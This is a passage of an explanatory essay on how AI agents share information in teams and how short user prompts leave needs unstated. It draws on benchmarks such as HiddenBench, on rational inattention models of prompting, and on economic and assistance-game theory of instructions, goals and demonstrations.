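In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested AI agents on true hidden profiles using their 65-task benchmark, HiddenBench. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency, without knowing that their information differs. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Either fact alone sounds manageable, but together they rule out the bridge.

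Across 15 models, teams chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for single agents with all the facts. To find out where the teams failed, Li and colleagues made every agent state everything it knew in the first round. On 18 of the tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The agents could combine the facts once they had them, but they rarely shared them unless forced to.

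Milder measures helped less. On three tasks, GPT-4.1 teams succeeded 20 percent of the time with an ordinary instruction to cooperate, 37 percent when they knew that their information differed, and 47 percent when told to share everything. Extending the discussion from 15 rounds to 20 lowered success from 23 to 13 percent. Discussion added 35 points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. Human groups had the same trouble on the three tasks, though to a lesser degree. They chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts from the start.

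A simple procedure worked far better. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarized the evidence before voting. GPT-4.1's success rate on the 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 80 percent, although nobody told the agents that their information differed. The 2026 paper *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* also suggests that agents need to voice their doubts.

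In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to decide after each message which agent should speak next and what to ask it for. The controller could ask an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute new evidence. On HiddenBench, it raised average success across 12 models from 26 percent with a fixed speaking order to 83 percent, which was 13 percentage points higher than the average for agents that received all the facts but did not discuss them. The improvement requires extra computation because the system tries the alternatives before choosing each step.

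This seems to conflict with TeamGym's finance results, in which a fixed order beat a coordinator. The results probably differ because the two systems asked different kinds of questions. Babu and colleagues' controller often asked the agent who had spoken least for facts that would help distinguish the options, without specifying a topic. Removing this kind of request reduced success the most. TeamGym's coordinator asked about particular topics and missed the others. Across the tests, a model's skill at solving problems alone did not reliably predict how well it worked in a team, and agents often failed to pass on short facts they could easily have stated.

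### What training on the final decision changed

Park and colleagues also tested whether agents could learn to communicate better when rewarded only for the quality of the final decision. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used GPT-5.5 to score the decisions.

In one experiment, researchers trained a coordinator and the team members together on contract problems. The average score on 36 validation problems rose from 12.0 to 22.4 percent. The coordinator learned to question every member, which it had done in 81 percent of problems before training, and its questions became slightly shorter, though neither change was specifically rewarded.

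The improvement in decisions did not carry over to 26 problems about merger agreements. The coordinator questioned every member in 20 of these problems before training and in all 26 afterwards, but the average score barely changed, from 5.1 to 5.6 percent. Training the members first and then the coordinator produced a similar gain on contracts, which also did not carry over.

Another experiment had no coordinator. Each speaker either chose the next speaker or ended the discussion and made the decision. After the model trained on finance problems, the average score rose from 26 to 39 percent on one validation set and from 54 to 68 percent on another. It also rose from 26 to 41 percent on new problems for teams of four, from a collection the model had trained on only in teams of two and three.

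Most of the validation gain came from better conversations. When Park and colleagues kept the same decision-maker but replaced untrained conversations with trained ones, scores rose by 7 points. Changing the decision-maker made no clear difference.

On the first validation set, the share of pivotal facts that appeared in the conversation rose from 38 to 54 percent. On the new four-member problems, it stayed at 63 percent, even though the share of conversations in which every member spoke rose from 63 to 83 percent. More of those teams reached a final decision, which may explain their higher scores.

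## What a short prompt tells a perfectly aligned assistant

The AI agents in those teams could send messages without penalty, up to a length limit. Each detail in a prompt takes a person time and thought to write, so they may sensibly leave some out. The assistant then fills the gaps from its prior. Its *default output* is what it produces from the prior alone.

*Rational inattention* is the study of what people choose to learn or transmit when each unit of information has a cost. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel with finite Shannon capacity. The alternative is to put a cost on each unit of information, which *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) interprets as the value of a manager's attention in other tasks.

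### Which details are worth mentioning

Suppose a person's need is a number, such as how formal a letter should be. Across requests it follows a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, which the assistant knows. The loss is the squared distance between the need and what the assistant produces. If the person transmits an amount $I$ of information, the lowest possible average error is $\sigma^2e^{-2I}$. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If $\lambda$ is once again the price of information, now per nat, the person and the assistant together want to minimize

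$$\sigma^2e^{-2I}+\lambda I.$$

A little more information reduces the error at the rate $2\sigma^2e^{-2I}$ and costs $\lambda$. The person should therefore keep explaining until the two are equal, which gives

$$I=\tfrac12\ln\frac{2\sigma^2}{\lambda}.$$

The remaining error is $\lambda/2$. If $\lambda\ge2\sigma^2$, even the first few words reduce the error too little to be worth writing, so the person says nothing and the error stays at $\sigma^2$. For needs that are worth mentioning, the final error depends only on $\lambda$, so someone whose needs are harder to predict writes more but ends up with the same error.

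Most requests involve several needs. The table shows three independent ones with $\lambda=1$.

| Need | Variance | Information sent | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 | 1.5 bits | 0.5 |
| Formality | 1 | 0.5 bits | 0.5 |
| Citation style | 0.25 | none | 0.25 |

The person has a definite wish about citations but would mention it only if the price fell below 0.5. The assistant uses its usual style every time, so it could seem indifferent to what the person wants. The variances also have to reflect how much each error matters. If errors in citation style were five times as harmful, the wish would count as having a variance of 1.25 and the person would mention it.

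The formula depends on the normal distribution and squared error. In *Rational Inattention*, Sims warns that economists have often assumed normally distributed uncertainty in problems where it is not optimal. Needs that change over time are harder to analyse. *Analytical Solutions to Rational Inattention Problems* gives exact answers for some cases that Sims had solved only numerically.

*Random Discrete Adjustment* shows that when the choice is between separate options, the best use of costly information makes the choice partly random. Suppose a person wants one of two equally likely page layouts, the right one is worth 1, and $\lambda=1$. Saying nothing is worth 0.5. A clear request always works but costs 0.69, leaving 0.31. The best plan is a hint that leads to the right layout 73 percent of the time, which carries 0.16 bits and is worth 0.62 after its cost. A vague prompt can therefore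 be the best one when each bit has a cost, because it carries fewer bits than a precise one. Lipman argued that a team never gains from vagueness, but he assumed a fixed number of words rather than a cost per bit.

### People who know their own need

In Sims's problem, the amount of information is chosen to be best on average, before anyone knows which need will arise. But someone writing a prompt usually knows whether they want something ordinary or strange, and can decide how much to explain. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this decision. The assistant in the model knows exactly how needs vary across the population and tries only to match the user's, so any mismatch comes from the limited information in the prompt.

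Each user has a need at some distance $d$ from the population average and chooses how precisely to communicate it. The assistant receives the need with some noise added, and produces a weighted average of what it received and the population average. If $w$ is the weight on the population average, the expected error is

$$w^2d^2+w(1-w)\sigma^2.$$

The first term comes from the pull towards the average and the second from noise in the message. The message stands for the whole exchange, including corrections and edits. Its cost is $-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\ln w$, which is zero for a user who sends nothing, since then $w=1$. A user can also do the work alone, without error, at a fixed cost $\Gamma$.

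To see who stays silent, consider a very weak message that lowers $w$ from 1 to $1-g$. It reduces the error from the pull towards the average by about $2gd^2$, adds about $g\sigma^2$ of noise and costs about $\lambda g/2$. It is worth sending only if

$$d^2>\frac{\sigma^2}{2}+\frac{\lambda}{4}.$$

With $\sigma=\lambda=1$, the boundary is $\sqrt{0.75}$, or 0.866. Castro and colleagues prove in their supplement that this formula is exact whenever $\lambda\ge\sigma^2$. When $\lambda$ is smaller, the boundary is closer to the average than the formula gives, because a substantial message becomes worthwhile before a very weak one does. At $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the formula gives 0.79, but the boundary is about 0.75, and users just beyond it already send about 0.7 bits.

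The table shows what happens to different users when $\sigma=\lambda=1$ and working alone costs 1.2.

| Distance from average need | What the user does | Information sent | Average output | Squared error | Error plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.86 | Accepts the default | none | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 1 | Explains | 0.5 bits | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
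| 2 | Explains | 1.1 bits | 1.57 | 0.36 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Works alone | none | 3 | 0 | 1.20 |

About 61 percent of users accept the default, 37 percent explain what they want, and the 1.4 percent who are more than about 2.45 from the average work alone. The worst results go to users who accept the default but are almost unusual enough for an explanation to be worth the effort. Someone 0.86 from the average ends up with twice the error of someone at 2. Users with more unusual needs still have the highest total loss, because they get their better results by writing longer explanations or doing the work themselves.

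Halving the price of information only reduces the share of users who accept the default from 61 to about 54 percent.

### Why outputs become alike

Outputs vary less than needs do when most people accept the default and the rest get something between the default and what they wanted. Castro and colleagues prove that this reduction in variety always occurs if everyone uses the assistant, and that it grows with the price of information. In the example with $\sigma=\lambda=1$, the outputs would have a variance of about 0.53, compared with 1 for the needs. They cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which readers found short stories written with generative AI more creative, but the stories were more similar to one another.

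Any bias in the assistant's default also affects the majority of users, who don't explain what they need. If the assistant's estimate of the average need is slightly off, nearly half of users get better results and the rest get worse ones, so the average loss barely changes. A company that tracked only user satisfaction could easily miss the error, even though it would shift what users as a whole produced. Users who explain their needs correct part of the error, and they correct more of it when explaining takes less effort.

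If everyone uses the assistant and $\lambda\ge2\sigma^2$, users do better on average when the assistant somewhat overestimates how much needs vary than when it knows the true variance. This is because its assumption about variance affects only people who send a message, and they have more unusual needs than the population as a whole. The assistant in the model does not account for this difference, because it uses the precision of a message to decide how far to trust it but never as evidence about the sender. An assistant that took a long, specific prompt as a sign of an unusual need would rely less on the average, and outputs would probably be less alike.

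Retraining can make the problem worse. If the next assistant learns from the last one's outputs and treats them as what people want, its prior becomes narrower, and the same message changes its output less. Users can partly compensate by explaining more, but some give up and accept the default. The resulting outputs then go into the next round of training.

The long-run outcome depends on the users with the most unusual needs. Castro and colleagues prove that if everyone uses the assistant and no need lies beyond some maximum distance from the average, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. If there is no maximum, a few people always have reason to keep explaining, so outputs never become completely identical in a finite number of rounds, although variety may still shrink towards zero. They believe it does for normally distributed needs but have not proved it. Simulations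 can't settle this, because a computer has to cut off the distribution somewhere. In the simulations, outputs also gather around a few points away from the average, because any peak in the training data attracts nearby requests.

People who work without the assistant stop the collapse. When its outputs become too uniform, those with unusual needs leave it, and their own work restores variety to the training data. In some simulations this produces a cycle, as they return to the improved assistant and the outputs narrow again. Adding human work to the training data also helps, especially work from people with unusual needs. Data from the 1 percent of people with the most extreme needs kept the variance of outputs at 0.57, while data from the 50 percent closest to the average kept it at only 0.05. Making communication easier can restore all the lost variety if it happens fast enough. Otherwise,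 the assistant may already rely so heavily on the average that it ignores every message.

### Failures of expression and failures of goals

Output from a short prompt can be bad because of poor communication or because of restrictions on what the system may produce. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) derive a separate lower bound on the loss from each in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*.

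The first limit applies however capable the model is. Suppose there are $K$ equally likely tasks, no single output suits two of them, and at most $B$ bits about the task survive the wording of the prompt and any rewriting inside the system. The system then acts on the wrong task at least

$$1-\frac{B+1}{\log_2K}$$

of the time. With 1,024 tasks and 4 bits, it is wrong at least half the time. The earlier calculation for a fixed set of messages gave a much lower success rate, because 16 messages can single out only 16 tasks. This formula limits only the average, so it also covers a person who explains everything on some days and nothing on others.

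Mguni and colleagues give the example of a patient who reports pain on a ten-point scale, though its true severity can be any value between 0 and 1. Two patients with different severities may give the same number, and no amount of training would let the system tell them apart. If the ten steps are equal, the typical error is about 0.03, which would be harmless unless the treatment required great precision.

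The second limit remains even if the system has complete information about what the user wants. Suppose a clinician needs the probability that a patient requires urgent care, and a safety policy prevents the system from reporting more than 60 percent. If the true probability is 90 percent, the best permitted answer is wrong, however fully the clinician describes the patient. The policy may be sensible, but for this clinician it has the same effect as a difference in goals.

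A user can test why the assistant failed by supplying the missing details. If the assistant then does well, it failed because the original prompt was incomplete. If it fails in the same way with complete instructions, the cause is its goals, its restrictions or its ability, and further tests would be needed to tell which.

How informative a prompt is depends on how much about the task reaches the part of the system that produces the answer, so a longer prompt is not necessarily more informative. Fifty pages of background may contain nothing about the one choice that matters, or an automatic summary may drop the sentence that covers it.

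### What prompts leave out and how well models guess it

An *underspecified prompt* leaves out requirements that the user has. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet such requirements anyway. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and wrote prompts that each stated 10 of a task's 20 requirements. They checked the outputs of GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 against all 20.

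Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points. But in 41.1 percent of cases, the model met the unstated requirement at least 98 percent of the time. The table shows how the success rate for unstated requirements varied.

| Type of unstated requirement | Cases in which the model reliably met it |
|---|---|
| Format | 70.7% |
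| Content | 39.9% |
| Style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only in some situations | 22.9% |
| Taken from developers' existing prompts | 65.2% |

We would expect this pattern from an assistant that relies on its prior. It opens with a summary because most people like one, but it often fails to warn a traveller about the weather, which matters only for some trips. Developers tend to specify the wrong things. Nearly two thirds of the requirements in their existing prompts were things the models did without being told, and only 14.3 percent applied to particular situations.

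A user who relies on the default also has to know what it is. Castro and colleagues assume the user does, but updates can change defaults. One update to GPT-4o made it 48 percent less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama, success rates fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9 percent of unstated requirements, almost twice the share of stated ones. A user who had sensibly left out one of these requirements would get worse results from the same prompt after the update.

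These models are now old, and stronger ones should be better at guessing. In the same study, o3-mini guessed 44.7 percent of unstated requirements, more than Llama did. Yet newer models still have trouble. In February 2026, *Implicit Intelligence* tested models on scenarios with unstated requirements, such as protecting privacy, providing accessibility and avoiding catastrophic mistakes. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all of them in 48.3 percent of scenarios. In *ProactBench*, Harfi, Salimi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on needs that users imply during a conversation. Standard benchmarks were poor predictors of one skill tested, offering something useful after the original task was done.

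A model can guess what people usually want, such as a summary, but not facts specific to one case, such as a patient's test result. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that complete prompts beat incomplete ones by 10.9 to 95.3 percentage points in mathematics, medicine and coding, and concluded that the missing information has to come from the user. This fits Yang and colleagues' results.

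The effect of a short prompt depends on what kind of information it leaves out. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or absent. Without a clear goal, the completion rate fell by 57.2 points, partly because agents stopped to ask for what they needed. Without clear context, agents used 66,600 more tokens on average and were no more successful. When the constraints were unclear, agents finished almost as often as before, but the share of runs that respected the constraints fell by 73 points. When the constraints were missing, every completed run broke them. Omitting constraints is the most dangerous omission for the user because the work looks finished.

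Research assistants can fail just as inconspicuously. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) followed three junior researchers for two weeks and collected 203 conversations in which the researchers reworded their first question after seeing an answer. In 176 of these conversations, the final question included information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45 percent left out the scope, such as a period or a population, 37 percent a technical term, and 33 percent a preference about the answer. Because the sample includes only conversations with a reworded question, it does not show how often first questions are incomplete.

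Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. The agents' reports met the original needs less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. The agents' search terms came less from the user's question and more from what the models had learned in training, so a user could receive a well-sourced answer to a slightly different question.

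### When users write in their own words

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Each agent received either the benchmark's original instruction or a version in the words of a simulated user. Another model played the users, who were experts, older people, young people and busy practical people. That model had the original instruction and could answer questions about it.

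On average, agents met 68.9 percent of the requirements with the original instruction and 44.1 percent with the users' own wording. Each model's score fell by 28 to 45 percent. Scores were highest with experts' requests, at 50.4 percent, and lowest with older users' requests, at 40.2 percent. In Castro and colleagues' terms, the experts may have a lower price of information because they know the names of the things they want.

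Missing information does not explain the whole drop. In 59.9 percent of the cases that lost points, the agent worked on what the user had asked for and still got it wrong. Some of those requests were probably too loose to act on correctly, but others may have been clear. In another 11.2 percent, the agent followed the user's instruction to stop before a step such as sending an offer, and the benchmark counted the missing step as a failure. Agents also missed about 31 percent of the requirements even with the original instruction, so much of their total failure had nothing to do with how users write.

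A high score did not guarantee a satisfied user either. When agents met every requirement of the original task, simulated users gave the top rating 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent when the request was the original instruction. Users had often added wishes that the benchmark did not check.

### Storing what the assistant should know

Memory, project files and standing instructions let a person explain something once and use it many times. If the same need applies to $n$ requests, the person and the assistant should minimize $n\sigma^2e^{-2I}+\lambda I$. An explanation is then worth giving whenever $\lambda<2n\sigma^2$. The citation style in the earlier example, with a variance of 0.25 and $\lambda=1$, was not worth mentioning in a single prompt, but it is worth storing if the person expects to make at least three requests. For 20 requests, the best note contains about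 1.7 bits and reduces the error per request from 0.25 to 0.025.

Stored information also shortens later prompts without necessarily improving the results. Suppose a file about the person's usual preferences lowers the variance of the assistant's uncertainty about length from 4 to 1. The person then sends 0.5 bits about length with each request instead of 1.5, and the error is still $\lambda/2$. The error falls only when the file brings the variance below $\lambda/2$.

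A software project described in *Codified Context* (2026) is consistent with this. Over 70 days and 283 sessions, the project gave coding agents a set of stored documents and specialized assistants. More than 80 percent of the 2,801 human prompts were 100 words or shorter, and each led to about six further steps that the agents took on their own. Building and maintaining the stored material accounted for 4.3 percent of substantive prompts. The paper doesn't compare the project with a version that lacked the documents, so the prompts might have been short anyway.

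The contents of the file matter more than whether one exists. Li and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the user's profile, but this did not recover the loss in task completion. A profile may show that someone is retired and careful with money, but it is unlikely to settle which of four hotels they want on Tuesday. Notes about earlier decisions on similar tasks would probably reduce the uncertainty more, although the experiment didn't test them.

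Stored instructions can also interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues found that models followed a single stated requirement 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 requirements in the prompt, the rate fell to 85.0 percent for GPT-4o and 79.7 percent for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but models also neglected many that did not. The rule that extra information never hurts a team assumes that members can ignore it without effort, and these models evidently could not. An automatic search for the most useful subset of requirements raised performance by 3.8 percent and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent, mostly by dropping what the model would have done anyway. Newer models may handle longer lists, but they will eventually have the same problem if people add an instruction after every complaint and never remove any.

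### What writing a prompt really costs

The models in this section measure the effort of communicating information by how much the information reduces uncertainty. This is mathematically convenient but a poor measure of effort. Attaching a contract takes a few seconds and can transmit thousands of bits, while explaining why a paragraph sounds cold may take ten minutes and transmit very few. Most of the experiments cannot correct the measure, because the researchers made their short prompts by deleting or rewriting text rather than by having people decide which details were worth typing.

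Often most of the effort goes into finding out what to say. In Wen and colleagues' sample, the researchers added the missing term or scope only after they had read an answer. Yang and colleagues calculate how many outputs a developer must inspect to discover an unstated requirement. If the requirement applies to 20 percent of requests, and the model violates it in half of those, one output in ten contains a violation. The developer must check 29 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Stating the requirement may then take a single line. Real coding sessions show the same order of events. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of exchanges between programmers and AI agents, has a category for corrections in which the user supplies information missing from the request.

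Raising a subject can also have a fixed cost, such as the effort of remembering that it matters. In the first example, transmitting half a bit about formality reduced the total loss from 1 to 0.85, so a fixed cost of 0.16 would be enough to make the person leave formality out. The same cost would hardly affect whether they discuss length, where explaining saves about 2.5. Fixed costs should therefore make prompts cover fewer subjects, each in more depth. A checklist or form that reminds people of the usual subjects might help more than a faster way to type.

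Castro and colleagues' measure also has the opposite fault, because it omits some of the information users convey. In the example with $\sigma=\lambda=1$, if everyone uses the assistant, the measure counts an average of only 0.30 bits per user, and the average error is about 0.31. By Sims's formula, no channel can reduce the error that far with less than about 0.85 bits. The rest comes from the user's choice of how much to explain, which the measure does not count. A user who says nothing about formality has in effect reported that the ordinary level will do. This uncounted message is accurate only if the user knows what the assistant treats as ordinary, and an update can change that without the user noticing.

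## Instructions, goals and examples as different kinds of message

A person who can say only a little must also choose what kind of message to send. Someone planning a trip could give an assistant an instruction, such as to book the 9.15 train. They could state a goal by explaining that arriving an hour earlier is worth $20 to them. Or they could give examples by showing the assistant the trains they took last month and letting it work out the pattern. The best choice depends largely on what the assistant can find out for itself and how many more trips it will have to plan.

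### Ordering a quantity or naming a price

Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways for a planner to control a producer. The planner can order a certain amount of a good, or announce a price and let the producer choose the most profitable amount. If the planner knew the costs exactly, the choice would not matter, because some price would lead the producer to make the right amount. But the producer discovers the true costs only after receiving the message. A list of instructions for every possible cost would solve the problem, but Weitzman argues that it would be expensive to draw up and hard to understand, so the planner sends a single price or quantity instead.

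Weitzman's producer wants to maximize profit, while the planner wants to maximize benefit minus cost. The model still applies to a team, where the price serves as a very short statement of the goal. A perfectly aligned agent that knows only that each unit is worth $p$ will keep producing until the next unit would cost more than $p$, just as a profit-seeking producer would.

Let $C''$ be how fast the cost of an extra unit rises as output grows, and $B''$ how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes, which is negative because each unit is worth less than the one before. The cost of an extra unit also differs from the planner's estimate by an unpredictable amount with variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of announcing a price over ordering a quantity is then approximately

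$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}+\frac{\sigma^2B''}{2C''^2}.$$

The first term is the saving from producing more when costs turn out low and less when they turn out high. The second is negative and measures the harm from unpredictable output. More uncertainty about costs makes the choice of message more important but doesn't change which is better. Prices are better when $C''$ is larger than $-B''$. For example, if $\sigma^2=4$ and $C''=2$, prices are better by 0.5 when $B''=-1$ and worse by 1 when $B''=-4$.

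The planner's uncertainty about benefits does not appear in the formula, as long as it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs. If benefits tend to be high when costs are high, orders become more attractive, because a producer who responds to a price cuts output when it is most valuable.

Weitzman expected orders to work better when the parts of an organization must fit together. A shortage of a specialized ball bearing leaves machines and materials idle along the production line, while surplus bearings sit in storage. Prices do better when many producers with independent costs supply the same good, since their deviations partly cancel out and the cheapest producers produce the most. In the example with $B''=-4$, the advantage of prices rises from −1 with one producer to 0 with two similar producers and 0.5 with four.

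A single price misleads an aligned agent by implying that every unit is worth the same. An agent that also knew $B''$ would adjust its output less and improve on a fixed order by $\sigma^2/[2(C''-B'')]$, which is always positive. In the two one-producer examples, this improvement is 0.67 and 0.33, which is more than the agent would gain from a price alone. Weitzman mentions that a planner could send a whole schedule of benefits, or a price with two tiers, but sets these aside to study the simplest messages. For a team, an order beats a price only because the price conveys too little about the goal. Similarly, someone who tells an assistant that more detail is valuable may need to add only "up to about ten pages".

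The comparison also assumes that the producer must act on the message for some time. In the trial-price procedures Groves and Radner describe, the centre raises the price of a resource when demand exceeds supply, lowers it when supply exceeds demand, and asks again. If such revisions were instant and free, the kind of message the centre sent first would hardly matter.

### When a description beats an instruction

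A planner who orders a quantity has one decision in mind, but people often want an agent to handle later cases too, including some they cannot foresee. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) study this in *How to talk so AI will learn*, using a game about mushrooms. The mushrooms come in nine kinds, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, red adds 0 and blue subtracts 2. Spots add 1, a solid pattern adds 0 and stripes subtract 1.

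A tourist comes to a patch with three kinds of mushroom and picks one. A guide who knows the values and can see the patch may send one message. An *instruction* names a mushroom to pick, and the tourist picks it whenever it is there and chooses at random otherwise. A *description* gives the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2", and the tourist uses it in every patch. If the tourist will visit $h$ patches and the guide can see only the first, the average value of a message is

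$$\frac1hU_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac1h\Big)U_{\text{future}},$$

where $U_{\text{present}}$ is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see and $U_{\text{future}}$ the expected reward in a random later one. Sumers and colleagues call $h$ the *horizon*, and use it to measure how independently an agent works.

Suppose the first patch contains a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a solid red one worth 0 and a spotted blue one worth −1. The table shows the average reward per patch if the tourist always picks whatever looks best. (The tourist in the model sometimes makes mistakes.)

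| Message | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 10 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick the spotted red one" | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.50 | **0.73** | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0.00 | 0.64 | **0.86** | **1.16** |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch but of little use afterwards, because the spotted red mushroom appears in only a third of patches and the tourist chooses at random in the rest. The message about green doesn't help in the first patch, which has no green mushrooms, but helps the most in later ones. The message about blue is a compromise between the two. As the horizon grows, simulated guides in the paper also shift from messages about the current patch to more general ones. Instructions also become more useful when a patch offers more choices, because one feature is then less likely to single out the best mushroom.

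To see whether people choose their messages this way, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to play the guide and kept the 99 who passed their checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists, choosing each message from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions. Each tourist would visit one visible patch and either 0, 1 or 3 unknown ones. Ninety-six guides used both kinds of message. Overall, the guides favoured instructions for tourists who would visit only the visible patch and descriptions for the others.

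The menus made descriptions unusually easy to give, since the guides already knew the value of every feature and only had to select it. A person who wants a report written "in the right tone" may find it much easier to correct a sentence than to describe the tone. A description in a prompt can therefore be more useful but also harder to write.

### Asking why the speaker chose the message

A listener can often learn more from a message than its words state. Suppose a client tells an assistant to book the 9.15 train. Half of all clients prefer early trains in general, and the other half only need this one today. Clients who only need this train always name it, while those with a general preference name it 30 percent of the time and state the preference the other 70 percent. Hearing the instruction should lower the assistant's probability of a general preference from 50 percent to $0.3/(1+0.3)$,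 or 23 percent. The instruction is thus evidence about future trips, although it does not mention them.

This is an application of Bayes's rule. If $w$ is what the speaker values and $u$ is the message, then

$$P(w\mid u)\propto P(u\mid w)P(w).$$

To use the rule, a listener needs a model of how speakers choose their messages, $P(u\mid w)$. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers from each message both what the guide values and the guide's horizon, meaning how many patches the guide had in mind. An instruction suggests a short horizon, so the listener generalizes cautiously from it, while a description suggests a longer horizon.

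They tested several listeners on the 2,772 messages that people had chosen. A listener who took each message at face value earned an average of 0.79 in new patches. One who inferred the horizon earned 0.94. This was slightly more than the 0.93 earned by a listener who knew the true horizon, apparently because people did not follow the theory exactly. Two listeners who each assumed a fixed horizon for every message earned 0.83 and 0.91. Always picking the best mushroom would have earned 1.75, so a listener who interpreted a single message well could get about half of the possible reward.

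The messages also helped listeners who went on to learn by trial and error. Over 25 further picks, a listener without a message fell 12.1 points short of the best possible total. The listener who took the message at face value fell 10.2 points short, and the listener who knew the horizon fell 9.4 short.

Most of the benefit of this reasoning came from instructions, whose literal meaning gives little information about new patches. With descriptions, the guides were more honest than the model predicted. A guide who only wanted the tourist to earn more would sometimes exaggerate, saying that spots were worth 2 so that a careless tourist would pay attention to them. The guides regularly chose the true value instead. A listener who could count on this honesty could infer even more.

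### Demonstrations that are meant to teach

People can also communicate by doing the task while the agent watches. AI systems usually learn from this through *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a person's goal by assuming that they are simply pursuing it well. But a person who knows that the agent is learning from them may behave differently.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this situation in 2016 as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI system share one payoff that only the human knows at the start. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a two-stage version in which the human demonstrates the task and the robot then does it alone. Since both receive whatever the robot earns, the human has reason to choose the demonstration that teaches the most, even if it is an odd way to do the task.

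In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement but not whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who wants to teach the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both people keep to the pavement.

What a robot infers from seeing someone on the pavement therefore depends on why it thinks the person is there. If the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, a robot that thinks the person is just walking puts the chance that it is allowed at 1/3, while one that thinks the person is teaching puts it at 0. If each robot states this probability, and the error is the squared distance from the truth (1 for allowed, 0 for forbidden), the average errors are as follows.

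| | Robot assumes teaching | Robot assumes ordinary walking |
|---|---|---|
| Person is teaching | 0 | 0.056 |
| Person is just walking | 0.25 | 0.167 |

Results are best when a teacher is teaching and the pupil knows it, and worst when a robot wrongly assumes it is being taught. The robot then takes a person's random choice of the pavement to mean that leaving the pavement is forbidden.

Milli and Dragan prove that the four payoffs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in any game where human and robot share a payoff. Let $T$ be a person who is teaching and $N$ one who is not, and let $r_T$ and $r_N$ be the robots that respond best to each. If $V$ is the shared payoff, then

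$$V(T,r_T)\ge V(T,r_N)\ge V(N,r_N)\ge V(N,r_T).$$

The first inequality holds because $r_T$ is the best response to a teacher, and the last because $r_N$ is the best response to an ordinary person. The middle inequality holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with $r_N$ as an ordinary person does. A robot that is unsure whether someone is teaching therefore risks less by assuming they are not, unless teachers are common enough that the gain from recognizing them outweighs the risk.

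Milli and Dragan tested this with demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per step, which gives eight possible combinations. Half of the task was the same for everyone, but only some participants learned that another person would watch their path and then play, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These participants often visited several safe colours and walked in loops over safe tiles.

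As the proof predicts, the robot that wrongly assumed teaching identified the safe colours less accurately than the one that wrongly assumed ordinary play. But the robot that assumed ordinary play also did slightly better when people were trying to teach, though not by a statistically significant margin. The robot that assumed teaching used a leading psychological model of teaching, which Ho and colleagues had fitted to these same demonstrations. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and that this variation does more harm to the robot that relies on teaching. Estimating how strongly each person was teaching did not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan also show that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead the robot to worse conclusions about their goals.

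The mushroom listener that inferred the speaker's horizon was more successful, perhaps because it could use the form of a message as a clue. Naming one mushroom is visibly different from describing a colour, whereas a walk across a grid looks much the same whether or not it is meant to teach. A person who gives an AI system an example could supply the missing clue in a few words, by saying whether the system should copy the example closely or whether it is just the most recent one available.

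### Showing choices or writing a prompt

People who know what they want may still be unable to describe it. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI agent learns more about a person's attitude to risk from their choices or from a prompt they write. They recruited US adults online and analyzed data from 267, after excluding those who pasted text into their prompts or wrote nothing informative.

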